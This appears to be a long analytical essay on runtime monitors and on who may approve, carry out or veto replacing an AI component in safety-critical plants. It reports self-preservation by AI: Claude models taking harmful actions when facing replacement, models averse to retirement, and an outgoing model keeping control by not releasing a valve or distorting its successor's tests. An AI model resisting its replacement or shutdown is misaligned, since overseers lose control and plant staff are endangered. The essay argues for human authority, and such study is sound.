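A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour as conditions change. Its designers commonly divide it into a managed part, which does the work users want, and a managing part, which observes and adapts the managed part. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) says that one purpose of this design is to minimise human intervention.

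The managing layer can do more than a Simplex monitor, which only chooses between controllers. *POLARIS* (2025) cites research on managing layers that switch between machine-learning models and others that use reinforcement learning to plan changes. A managing layer that learns is itself an AI component, so it loses a monitor's main advantage of being simple enough to verify.

Engineers can put a separate check on the managing layer. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tool, Lotus@Runtime, that rechecks a model of the system when it changes and sends a notification if the system no longer has a required property. Someone still has to decide what happens after the notification. If the managing layer can choose only among installed models that people have already approved, it has similar power to the automatic switch between the A320's flight computers. If it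 can train or install a new model, doing so is a modification and needs the same authority as any other modification.

### Tests with learned controllers

Recent tests show that monitors can work with learned controllers, at least on small machines. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that follows a path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They tested it in two kinds of simulation and then on a real robot, with a neural controller trained to copy another controller. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the monitor also protected it from the neural controller's errors.

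The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to reach a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case still used less than 10% of the time between commands, but it was almost 150 times the average. An engineer who calculated the takeover point from the average would overestimate how quickly the monitor responds in the worst case.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) focused on separating the neural networks from the safety components. They ran the networks under an ordinary operating system and put the monitor, the safety controller and the connections to sensors and motors in an isolated section of the same chip. With this design, the monitor can also switch to the safety controller when a network's answer misses its deadline.

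They tested the design on a rotary pendulum and a four-wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the set of recoverable states. The rover could meet too many kinds of hazard to describe neatly in equations, so its monitor used limits such as maximum speed and distance from obstacles. In both cases, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. Like the experiments of Jäger and colleagues, these tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they are far too small to measure failures that should occur only once in 10,000 demands.

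### When a monitor does not help

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback does not have to do the AI component's job. A rover can stop, for example, and an aeroplane, which cannot stop in flight, may be able to circle in a safe area. If the fallback is a pilot, the pilot needs time to understand the situation and enough recent practice to handle it.

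The fallback also has to fail in different circumstances from the AI component. Identical copies share software faults, so the established defence in nuclear plants, according to *GURU* (2026), is to use different designs. An earlier version of the same neural network may be a good version to roll back to, but it is a poor safety controller because it probably learned from much of the same data and may miss the same cases.

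Damage to the plant can invalidate the calculation too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the tank's valve became stiff and took 6 seconds to close, the monitor would have to take over at 86 cm. A monitor still set to 92 cm would let the tank overflow, even though its software had no fault.

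Some dangers involve variables that the monitor does not measure. The tank's monitor prevents overflows, but it would not detect an AI controller letting the tank run dry and ruining a pump. Closing the inlet valve would then make the problem worse. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a related problem in simulated driving. A monitor that checked only the safety of the vehicle's immediate movements was not enough when the higher-level instructions were wrong, so the researchers added a check on those instructions.

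The gas-leak detector is a harder case, because its network performs part of the safety function. A monitor would have to detect leaks that the network missed. Classic Mode could provide a simple check in a quiet plant, but its range is too short near loud compressors. If engineers had a simple, verified part that could reliably find leaks there, they would not need the network. Monitors are therefore much better suited to AI components that control a process than to those that detect danger.

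Needless switching also has drawbacks. A cautious estimate of the recoverable states makes the monitor intervene too early, and the plant loses some of the performance the AI component was installed to provide. In the tank, the top 8 cm can never be used. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will also interrupt the plant about every 12 days.

Rapid switching back and forth, which engineers call chattering, can wear out equipment and make the system unstable. One remedy is to return control only when the system is well inside the safe range. The tank's monitor might take over at 92 cm and hand control back only when the level has fallen to 80 cm. Other designs let the controllers exchange information. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design called Neural Simplex reduces unnecessary fallbacks by passing limited information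 from the safety controller to the complex one. In *Synergistic Simplex* itself, the learned and safety parts cooperate on perception. Information passed to the safety part needs strict checks, because a fault in the AI component could otherwise cause the safety part to act wrongly.

### A change of control is not a replacement

When the tank's monitor closes the valve, the AI controller is still installed and still approved. How long it stays out of control depends on the design. In the traditional Simplex design, the safety controller stays in control for good, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, so one false alarm can put the AI component out of use until a person acts. F3269 requires the monitor to be able to return control to the complex function. A plant could reasonably divide the decisions like this:

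| Event | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| The AI controller loses control at 92 cm | The monitor |
| It regains control at 80 cm | The monitor, under a rule that people approved |
| It stays off after three takeovers in a week | The shift supervisor |
| A new version takes its place | The plant manager, after an impact analysis |
| The takeover level changes | The plant manager, after an impact analysis and an independent assessment |

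Of the six powers over a change, the monitor therefore has only a temporary form of the power to withdraw.

Supporters of runtime assurance can argue that the new version in the fourth row hardly needs approval. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, because the verification never relied on that controller. F3269 similarly allows upgrades to the complex function after certification, to "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval". This is an advantage over a design without a monitor, for which Morikawa and Matsubara would have engineers revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining.

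The argument is sound for the monitor's logic, but the risk of an accident also depends on how often the safety controller has to take over. Suppose a takeover fails once in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because the valve sticks. If the old AI controller triggers 12 takeovers a year, one will fail about every 830 years. If a retrained version triggers a takeover every day, one will fail about every 27 years, even though the monitor hasn't changed. F3269 therefore advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller.

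Before a plant approves a new version of the AI controller, it can run that version on live data without using its output, as Simplex does, and count the commands that would have triggered a takeover. The count is only an estimate, because the new controller's commands would have changed the level in the tank. If the count is no higher than for the old version, and the equipment and its limits are unchanged, the plant manager has good grounds for a short impact analysis. A change to the takeover level warrants a much longer one, because a mistake there removes the protection from every later version of the AI controller.

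## The case for letting an AI component take part in its own handover

The tank's monitor is dependable because it uses nothing that the AI controller reports, but this also means it can't use anything helpful the controller has learned in service. Supporters of participation can argue that the component has such information, might detect its own faults early, and could do some of the work of the handover. They can also argue that some language models have interests of their own. Only part of this case has been published, and most of it concerns systems that are not safety-critical.

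### Does anyone propose giving the component the final say?

Proposals to give a component final authority over its own replacement are hard to find. IEC 61508, European aviation law and the FDA's change plans all leave the decision with people or organisations.

Ordinary business computing has a fairly close parallel to an AI component taking part in its own handover. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes IBM's plan for computer systems that manage themselves according to goals set by an administrator. Components in such a system might receive notices of new upgrades and "decide for themselves when to apply the upgrade", possibly with guidance from a person or another component. Since the guidance is optional, a component could in principle put off an upgrade forever.

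Even so, this is less than final authority over replacement. Kephart and Chess also describe an alternative in which the system creates new components and removes the old ones, without involving them, once the new ones have been shown to work. The main example is an accounting system that installs five new modules, finds faulty output from three of them within minutes and returns to its old version. An accounting department can correct a few minutes of wrong figures afterwards, but a gas plant can't go back and detect a leak it missed during those minutes.

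### Bumpless transfer, or what the successor needs to know

The argument from knowledge is that the outgoing component should help with the handover because it holds information its successor needs. The application of this argument to AI components is our reconstruction. Control engineers have dealt with the underlying problem for decades without concluding that the old controller should have any authority.

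A common type of industrial controller adds two terms to get its output. The proportional term is the current error (the gap between the desired and the measured value) multiplied by a fixed gain. The integral term builds up from past errors. Suppose the output holds a valve at 60%, the error is 2 and the new controller has a gain of 5. Its proportional term will be 10, so its integral term has to start at 50:

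$$I = u - Ke = 60 - 5 \times 2 = 50$$

Here $u$ is the output, $K$ the gain and $e$ the error. If the integral term started at zero, the valve would jump from 60% to 10% at the switch. Engineers use the term "bumpless transfer" for a switch without such a jump. *Implementation*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced PID Control* (2006), explains that a controller is a dynamic system, so its internal state has to be correct when it takes over.

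Copying the old controller's integral term would not work. If the old gain was 10, the old integral term was 40, and a new controller that started from 40 would move the valve to 50%. Bendtsen, Stoustrup and Trangbæk (2005), in *Bumpless Transfer between Observer-based Gain Scheduled Controllers*, give the correct conversion:

$$x_2 = \frac{(K_{P1} - K_{P2})e + K_{I1}x_1}{K_{I2}}$$

In this formula $x$ is the stored sum of past errors, $K_P$ and $K_I$ are the proportional and integral gains, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the old and new controllers. The successor seems to need $x_1$, which only the old controller holds. But $K_{P1}e + K_{I1}x_1$ is simply the old controller's output $u$, so the formula becomes

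$$x_2 = \frac{u - K_{P2}e}{K_{I2}}$$

A technician can measure $u$ on the wire to the valve. The formula no longer contains the old controller's internal state or its gains.

Other methods also rely on measurements from the plant. In *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a course notebook, the incoming controller runs in the background and keeps adjusting its integral term so that its output matches the one actually applied to the plant. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes switching from manual to automatic control by filling the controller's memory with recent measurements and control signals before connecting it. More complex controllers may have no exact solution, so *$\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) picks the starting state that would have most closely reproduced the turbine's latest recorded input and output.

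The argument from knowledge is therefore weak for simple controllers. It is stronger when a component has information missing from the plant's records. For example, the night shift may have told a language model in the control room that a certain gauge sticks in cold weather, and nobody wrote it down. Both the successor and the engineer who analyses the change need to know this. The argument supports letting the component help carry out the handover and contribute to the impact analysis, but neither role requires authority. The plant can also avoid depending on the old model by having it copy such remarks into a readable log as they come in.

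A smooth handover can also preserve a mistake. If the plant is replacing the old controller because it opens the valve too far, a bumpless transfer starts the new one with the valve too far open. Someone has to decide whether a sudden change in the valve's position would be better.

### What shift handover adds

Staff at dangerous plants hand over to each other every day, and failures in those handovers have contributed to serious accidents. According to the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10*, poor communication, especially at shift handover, was a key contributor to the accidents at Piper Alpha, Grangemouth, Texas City and Buncefield. HSE reports that Sellafield discharged highly radioactive liquid into the sea in 1983 after a failure of communication between shifts. It recommends that outgoing staff prepare for the handover, that both sides talk face to face, and that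 incoming staff cross-check what they hear.

Air traffic controllers follow a more exact procedure, set out in the FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014). The incoming controller first studies the displays, listens to the radio traffic and says when the briefing may begin. The outgoing controller then explains anything unusual and answers questions. Responsibility passes when the incoming controller indicates that they have taken over. The outgoing controller stays for a while to check for omissions and see whether the incoming controller needs help.

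An AI component could fill much of the outgoing controller's role by producing a briefing, answering the engineers' questions and running in the background while people compare its output with its successor's. The FAA makes both controllers equally responsible for a complete briefing, but the incoming controller has to be satisfied before accepting the position. In a model handover, it would be best for a person to make that decision, because a new model's report that it is ready is not enough to show that it is.

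The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Operations Turnover* (1993) goes further and lets the outgoing operator refuse to hand over. The operator judges whether the relief is alert and coherent. If the relief seems unfit, the operator keeps the post and immediately notifies a supervisor. This is a good precedent for letting an outgoing model pause its replacement, for example when the successor's outputs make no sense. The power to pause would give the model a temporary share in approval, which puts the design at degree 4 of self-managed handover.

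The precedent has limits, though. An operator's refusal brings in a supervisor, who can find another relief, and most operators would rather go home than work a second shift. The refusal also concerns only the relief's fitness that day, so it doesn't let operators choose their permanent successors. And the Department of Energy provides for handovers in which the outgoing operator can't take part, such as after an injury. A qualified relief then inspects all the panels, reads the logs and the latest checklist, and ideally talks to the supervisor.

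A plant could copy the useful part by treating the model's objection as an alarm. The objection would pause a planned handover for, say, 15 minutes and call the shift supervisor, who could end the pause at any time. If nobody answered, the plant would go to its safe state or to a fallback that people had already approved. The pause should not apply when people are removing the model because it is faulty, since pausing would keep the faulty model in control.

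### A component may detect its own drift first

A leak detector gives no sign when it misses a leak, so people may not notice for months that its neural network no longer suits the plant. But the detector receives every sound, so it could compare the sounds with its training recordings and request a replacement when they no longer match. Kephart and Chess expected components to monitor themselves continually and log the results as a basis for changes. The idea that an AI component in a safety-critical system could request its own replacement is another reconstruction based on their work.

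The argument gives good support for letting a component propose a change (degree 1). A false request does little harm because a person reads it before anything happens. Suppose a plant has 50 detectors and each wrongly reports drift on 1% of days. The maintenance engineer would get about 180 false requests a year, or one every two days, which is tiresome but manageable.

If each request took the detector out of service automatically, some part of the plant would lose cover about 180 times a year for no reason. Real drift could be worse, because a new compressor that changed the background noise might trigger the drift check in every nearby detector with the same network, and they would all go out of service together. Self-diagnosis therefore supports letting a component withdraw itself only where a fallback is ready and can cope with many components leaving at once.

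A separate program can often run the same comparison, as in the design by Myklebust and colleagues, which assigns monitoring to another component. The AI component's advantage is access to its internal signals, such as its confidence in each judgement, but it can export these to a log. These signals are also unreliable on their own, because a network can be confidently wrong. The absence of a handover request should never count as evidence that a component is healthy, and people still need their own tests.

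### The cost of leaving AI labour out

AI systems already write code, run tests and operate release pipelines. A rule that kept them out of every replacement would slow the work and leave worse components in service for longer. Kephart and Chess made an early form of this argument for ordinary computing. They wrote that merging two systems could take teams of expert programmers months, and that tracing a serious fault could take several weeks. They proposed letting systems find the cause of a fault, install a known fix and test again. They did not argue that an outgoing AI model should do this work for its own successor, so that extension of their argument is also a reconstruction.

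Suppose a language model summarises alarms for control-room staff, and the plant wants to test its successor on 10,000 past alarms. At a minute per summary, a person would need 167 hours to check them all. Overnight, the old model could compare the new summaries with its own and mark, say, 150 that differ in substance. A person would then need seven and a half hours to check those and a random 300 of the rest, in case both models made the same mistake. If the 300 contain no errors, the person can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unmarked summaries are wrong.

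The plant saves nearly all the reading time, and the old model has only sorted the material, without approving anything. The random sample guards against bad sorting. The labour argument supports giving the component a share in analysing, carrying out and verifying a change, which together take up most of the hours in a replacement. It doesn't support letting the component approve the change, because approval takes a manager far less time than the testing does.

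It also gives little support to using the outgoing model in particular. Another AI tool could compare the summaries just as well, and would be safer if the outgoing model tended to favour its own answers. The outgoing model is convenient because the plant has already installed it and connected it to the right data.

### Retirement interviews and the model's possible interests

The last argument is moral, and it is the only one a company is acting on. If a model has preferences that matter morally, people should at least hear them before retiring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes this possibility seriously but calls it the most speculative of its reasons for acting. Another reason is safety, because in Anthropic's tests some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company hopes a less troubling retirement process will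 reduce that risk.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced generally neutral comments on retirement and a few requests, including a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page.

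Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and, on request, to developers. The model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. Staff review each essay before posting it and can veto it, though they intend to use the veto rarely. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

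Anthropic decides when a model retires. Its public list, *Model deprecations*, shows that it announced Opus 3's retirement on 30 June 2025, four months before it published the commitments. The interview could affect what happened afterwards, but Anthropic had already decided to retire the model. In terms of the six powers, the process lets a model propose things but gives it no part in approval or withdrawal.

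Outside reactions to the commitments differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised them as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but asked for more access to old models. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, objects strongly to how AI companies retire models. According to the group's data, many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement, and newer ones are much less so. Fiora Starlight suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

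If that suspicion is right, a calm answer in an interview is poor evidence that a model has no objection. A stated objection may be unreliable too, and Anthropic accepts that the interview setting can bias the answers. This uncertainty is a reason to record what models say and to keep their weights so that a company can restore them later, but it is a weak reason to let a model delay its removal from a plant where a fault could kill someone.

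Anthropic's commitments concern general-purpose models, not safety-critical parts, and the leak detector's network could not answer an interviewer's questions. But a plant with a language model in its control room could interview it before the removal date, and might learn about the sticking gauge that way. The removal should go ahead on schedule even if nobody finds time for the interview, unless a person with authority over the change postpones it.

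## Whether existing practice rules out a model managing its own handover

None of the rules described so far deals directly with a model that manages its own handover. An engineer who wants to build one has to infer whether existing practice allows it from which people and organisations hold each of the six powers today.

On the reading that best fits the rules, an AI component may supply data and trigger a request for a change. It may also carry out approved steps if people have assessed it as a tool. It may not approve the change, act as the independent assessor of its successor or veto its own withdrawal. This reading allows degrees 1 and 2 of self-managed handover under certain conditions and rules out degree 4. It allows degree 3, in which the model tests its successor, only if a person has judged the test results to be sound.

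### The six powers, one at a time

IEC's draft of IEC 61508-1 gives an example of how a plant can turn operating records into a request for a change. Staff record failures and demands in a database and compare the actual rates with those in the risk analysis. If a rate is higher than predicted, they revise the analysis and request a modification. An AI component could do all the counting and comparing, but its own request has no effect until someone with authority issues it.

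The rules on impact analysis are vaguer. IEC says an analysis "shall be carried out" but doesn't specify by whom. IEC 61511-1, whose 2003 edition appears in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety — Safety instrumented systems for the process industry sector* (2009), is more specific and requires persons, departments or organisations to be competent for the activities for which they are accountable. A note lists what competence should cover, including the relevant regulations and the possible consequences of an accident. A recent language model might do well in an exam on much of that list, but nobody can discipline it or take away its licence. A model may therefore draft the analysis, but a named engineer has to answer for it.

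Neither standard gives a job title for the person who approves a change. IEC 61511-1 requires that modification "shall not begin without proper authorization". It also requires the company to identify who is responsible for carrying out and reviewing each phase, and to tell them their responsibilities.

IEC 61511-1 calls for modification work to be done "with" qualified personnel, not "by" them. This wording fits a design in which software transfers the settings while a trained technician supervises, though the choice of word was probably not deliberate.

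The difference between verification and functional safety assessment matters for degree 3. Verification shows that the results of one phase meet that phase's requirements. IEC lets how independent verification must be vary with the size, complexity and novelty of the project. For the functional safety assessment, IEC requires that "one or more persons" be appointed. Tests run by an outgoing model can therefore contribute to verification, but they cannot replace the assessment.

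As for withdrawal, IEC 61511-1 requires operators to learn how to use the bypass and manual shutdown switches in their area. Operators could not rely on that training if the model could block the switches.

The table below extends this to the other sectors. "Explicit" means a law, standard or guidance document names who holds the power or directly permits the arrangement. "Implied" means the answer follows from a requirement written for another purpose. "Open" means the rules described so far do not settle it.

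| Power | Industrial plant | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the change | Implied: the component may trigger a request, which a person authorises | Implied: it may supply monitoring data, from which a company or regulator proposes a change | Implied: its data may trigger retraining if the approved plan provides for this |
| Analyse its impact | Implied: it may help as an assessed tool | Explicit in EASA's guidance: an organisation may use an AI tool if it verifies the output or qualifies the tool | Open: the manufacturer is responsible whatever tools it uses |
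| Approve it | Implied: it may not | Explicit: the regulator or an approved design organisation decides | Explicit: FDA decides, or the manufacturer within its own authority or an approved plan |
| Carry it out | Implied: it may, with qualified staff | Implied: it may help load software. Explicit: authorised staff release the aircraft | Explicit: software may install updates under an American plan. Open: whether the outgoing model may do so |
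| Verify the result | Implied: it may run tests as a tool. Explicit: persons make the safety assessment | Implied: its tests may count if people check them or qualify it as a tool | Open: a plan could propose it as a test instrument |
| Withdraw the component | Implied: it has no veto | Explicit: an airworthiness directive binds the airline, so it has no veto | Explicit in the EU AI Act, once the rules apply: people can stop the system, and the provider must correct or withdraw a non-compliant one |

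The exclusion is weakest in the industrial column, where nearly every answer is inferred. A plant that wants to prevent its AI components from giving approval should therefore write that rule into its own procedures rather than assume the standard already contains it.

### Could a model count as a "person" or a "unit"?

Supporters of self-managed handover can reply that the committees wrote "persons" because, in the 1990s, only people could do the job. IEC also described its framework as robust enough "to cater for future developments", which is a reason to interpret it by its purpose rather than its exact wording. The standards already allow organisations as well as individual people to hold responsibilities, and the list in IEC 61511-1 ends with "other units".

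Authorisation is meant to ensure that someone reads the impact analysis carefully before work starts, and it also determines who answers for the decision. A model might read the analysis more carefully than a tired manager at the end of a shift. But an organisation can answer for the decision because it has directors, money and perhaps an operating licence to lose. A model has none of these, so the responsibility would fall back on whoever installed it.

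The phrase "other units" is also weak support. It appears in a requirement to inform the responsible parties, including licensing authorities, of their responsibilities. The obvious reading is a team or committee that the company does not call a department. A lawyer could argue that the phrase covers a model, but a plant manager would be unwise to rely on that argument after an accident.

A future edition of the standards could give models a formal role, and that might be sensible for some tasks. But standards don't let designers act as independent assessors of their own work, however honest they are, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. The same precaution would still make sense for an outgoing model that tests its successor against its own idea of the right answer, whether or not it has anything like a wish to stay in service.

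### "Not recommended" and automatic updates

Another provision of IEC 61508 lets a company choose a less independent assessor than the tables recommend if it explains why in writing. This might seem to let the company justify having no human assessor at all.

A model could not carry out the assessment alone, at least under IEC's 1997 wording. That wording requires one or more persons to be appointed, and its recommendations cover only how independent the assessors should be. IEC 61511-1 similarly requires the assessment team to include at least one senior competent person from outside the design team. A model can help such a team, but a team made up only of models would not comply.

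The "not recommended" ratings for AI and for dynamic reconfiguration don't help settle whether a model may manage its own handover either. On the permissive reading, a neural network may perform a safety function if its use is well justified, but that permission doesn't extend to deciding what performs the function next.

Advance approval is a better counterexample, because a plan approved in the United States can already let software install a new model without a person reviewing that version. A manufacturer could propose a plan in which the outgoing model tests its successor, and the FDA would have to judge that test method like any other. Manufacturers may skip planned updates, so keeping the old version in use when its successor fails the test would still follow the plan.

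The rule against a veto therefore needs more precise wording. An outgoing model's bad verdict may keep a particular successor out of service, provided people have approved that arrangement, but it may not keep the outgoing model in service. A hospital can usually reject the successor and still remove the old model, because doctors can read scans without the program. In a plant where the successor is the only alternative, rejecting it keeps the old model in service, so whoever controls the successor's test result controls the old model's removal. Such a plant needs a fallback other than these two models.

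### Is a second copy independent?

The plant might use a different model to check the successor. IEC 61511-1 defines an independent person as someone who is separate from the activities in the phase being assessed and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent organisation needs separate "management and other resources", much as in IEC 61508.

If the outgoing model carries out part of the handover, it does not meet even the definition for a person. A second copy that only runs the tests is separate from that work, so it would meet the definition if it were a person. It would not meet the definition for an organisation if the same managers were responsible for both copies.

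A different model from the same maker is harder to classify. If an outside assessor runs it, the management is separate, but the same engineers may have built both models from much of the same data. It is unclear whether training data count as "other resources", because the definition was written decades before the question arose. If the outside assessor uses a model from another maker, the assessor clearly qualifies as independent, but that independence belongs to the assessor and the model is a tool the assessor chose.

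Separate management protects the assessment from pressure, such as a project leader who wants the new model running by Friday. It does not protect against shared blind spots. A calculation based on an example from Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, shows how much this matters. Two object detectors use different cameras, and each finds 85% of the vehicles. If their failures are independent, the share that both miss is

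$$0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.0225$$

or about 2%. Two copies of one detector looking at the same images would both miss the same 15%. Bloomfield and colleagues add that different algorithms using the same inputs need more care, because their independence is harder to show.

A copy of the outgoing model therefore adds almost nothing as a second checker, even if another company runs it. An assessor who relies on a model should show that nobody on the project manages that model and that it fails in different cases from the model under test.

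### What AI-specific guidance adds about retirement

Newer guidance on AI covers switching systems off in more detail. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the American standards agency's risk management framework, has a provision (Govern 1.7) on decommissioning AI systems safely and without increasing risk. Another, Manage 2.4, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

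Manage 2.4 comes close to ruling out a veto by the model. An organisation can hardly claim to have a shutdown mechanism in place if the mechanism depends on the cooperation of the misbehaving system. The provision also requires people to understand their responsibilities, so a plant would fall short if its written procedure made the shift supervisor responsible for disconnecting the model but the supervisor thought only the manufacturer could do it.

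NIST's framework also gives an organisation's executive leadership responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. It calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. NIST wants organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI, which can also serve as fallbacks. But the framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, and NIST is revising it.

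Two copies of NIST's supporting material on myctrl.tools are useful for planning. *MANAGE-2.4* treats bypassing, disengaging and decommissioning as separate responses, which may apply to one component or a whole system. It also notes that performance inconsistent with the intended use does not always increase risk, so an unexpected result need not lead to permanent removal. *GV-1.7-002* lists factors for generative AI, including connections to other systems, data leaks after decommissioning and users' emotional entanglement with the system. Such entanglement could matter even in a chemical plant, where a night shift that has talked to the same control-room model for years may be reluctant to switch it off.

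The Australian government's *Statement 40* is firmer. It requires agencies to define the scope of a decommissioning, analyse its impact and announce the retirement in advance. As part of the impact analysis, the agency must look for alternatives that keep the service running.

The international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, ISO/IEC 5338, includes a process for disposal. According to its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), AI systems differ from ordinary software partly because people can measure their decay, which occurs when the incoming data or the desired output changes. The draft therefore includes a process for continuous validation as well as one for maintenance. For safety-critical systems, however, it refers readers to TR 5469, which is non-binding.

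Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced a forthcoming NIST profile that will give more detailed American guidance on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They want it to cover fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. Their note does not discuss who may replace or retire an AI component, so the profile could usefully address this.

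### The Adelard templates

The templates from Bloomfield and colleagues are a practical way to test a proposed handover. The group wrote them for a British defence laboratory, to cover autonomous systems that contain learned components. Each template outlines a safety argument, and an engineer fills it in with claims and evidence about a particular system.

One template for arguing that a system will stay safe as it changes requires the engineer to support three claims: the agreed changes are adequate, people implement and deploy them correctly, and the arrangements for making changes are adequate. The engineer then looks for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false or its support too weak. The argument is ready only when the engineer has answered them or accepted the remaining doubt.

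Several of their defeaters apply directly to replacing a model. Engineers may be unable to trace a change in a learned component back to a requirement, and the suggested remedy is more testing, including regression tests that compare the new version with the old. If they can't predict the full effect of a change, they can release it to a few systems first. If changes come too often for the process to handle, the remedy is to define acceptable ranges for the parameters and keep a monitor on the system.

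Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that accountability becomes harder when a system takes decisions "with light oversight". They don't rule out a role for such a system in a change, and they remind engineers that failing to update can be the greater risk. But someone still approves the updated safety argument when the change is finished. If an outgoing model did most of the work, that person needs enough evidence to be able to disagree with it.

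### Worked example: a flow controller that replaces itself

Suppose a chemical reactor produces heat, and a learned model controls the flow of cooling water. The manufacturer has supplied a newer version. The plant's first design leaves the handover to the outgoing model:

1. It compares its inputs with its training data and chooses when to hand over.
2. It gives the successor 1,000 recorded situations. The successor passes if the two models agree in at least 99% of them on whether to open the valve, close it or leave it alone.
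3. It releases the valve, and the successor takes control.
4. It watches the successor for a day and takes the valve back if they disagree too often.

How strictly the rules apply depends on what protects the reactor if the flow goes wrong. If a separate safety system can shut the reactor down, the model is part of the ordinary control system, and IEC 61511-1's modification procedure doesn't cover it directly. A note only advises reviewing whether the change affects the nature or frequency of demands on the safety system. A plant might pass that review with much of the first design intact.

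This reactor has no such protection, and stopping the flow would make it overheat. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards printing, some processes are safe only under continuous control, and the function that provides it is called a safety instrumented control function. It describes such systems as rare and says engineers should design each one as a special case. The full modification procedure therefore applies.

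Step 1 fails because the work starts without an authorised request, an impact analysis or approval. The model also has no way to detect that technicians plan to take the emergency pump apart that afternoon. In the amended design, the model's warning goes to the maintenance engineer, who turns it into a request. After the analysis and the independent assessment, the plant manager approves the change for Tuesday between 10:00 and 12:00. The model may pick a calm minute within those two hours. If it has not chosen by noon, the handover goes ahead unless the shift supervisor postpones it.

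Step 2 lets an unassessed tool replace the safety assessment. It also measures the wrong thing. Say the outgoing model is right in 970 of the 1,000 situations. The successor corrects 20 of the 30 errors but makes 5 new ones, so it is right in

$$970 + 20 - 5 = 985$$

The models disagree in at least those 25 situations, so their agreement can be no higher than 97.5%, and the better model fails. An exact copy of the outgoing model, with all 30 errors, would score 100%.

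In the amended design, engineers work out the correct action for each situation in advance and set a pass mark that includes a limit on new errors. Once people have assessed the outgoing model as a tool, it may run the test and list the differences. An engineer then examines the five new errors, because one could be a failure to open the valve while the reactor is heating up. A human assessor from an independent organisation, as in the gas-detector example, reviews the method and the results.

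Step 3 gives the outgoing model a veto, because it can keep control of the valve by not releasing it. This requires no motive, since a crash at the wrong moment would have the same effect. The step can also leave the valve with no controller. Suppose the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute without cooling, and the reaction runs out of control at 12 °C above normal, which takes 6 minutes. If an operator needs 5 minutes to notice the problem and reach the panel, and emergency cooling needs another 2 to stop the rise, the cooling takes effect a minute too late.

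The plant therefore installs a switch, separate from both models, that connects the valve to one controller at a time. The successor runs in the background before the switch moves. If the successor sends no valid command for one second, the switch connects a simple conventional controller that can keep the reactor cool, though less efficiently. An operator can also connect this controller by hand, and neither action requires the outgoing model's approval.

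Step 4 lets a component that people have withdrawn put itself back into service. IEC 61511-1 calls for procedures to keep unauthorised items out of service, and this design would bypass them. The step would also cause trouble in the 20 situations where the successor is right and the old model is wrong. In the amended design, a verified monitor tracks temperature and flow and switches to the conventional controller if either reaches a preset limit. The old model can keep running for the day with its output disconnected. The shift supervisor may restore it only under a rollback that the plant manager included in the original approval.

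The amended design can support all three of Adelard's claims, provided someone maintains the switch, the monitor and the test cases for later handovers. The outgoing model still makes the request, chooses the minute and runs the repetitive tests. If it crashed on Monday night, an engineer could run the 1,000 situations with an ordinary program, and the switch could still connect the successor on Tuesday.

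## Whether AI components would distort decisions about their replacement

In the amended reactor design, the outgoing model still requests its own replacement and runs the tests on its successor. People check the results, but much of the information they check comes from the model or from a plant it has been running. A component can distort this information just by doing its job, without any aim of its own. A component that plans its actions might also act to stay in service. The evidence for accidental distortion is much stronger than for deliberate distortion, and it covers simple predictors as well as language models.

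### How a successful alarm comes to look like a false one

Suppose a hospital program flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. Doctors treat all 100 and save 20 of the 40. The records now show only 20 deteriorations, and the 20 patients the program helped to save look like false alarms. Its precision (the share of its alarms that prove right) therefore appears to be 20% when it was 40%.

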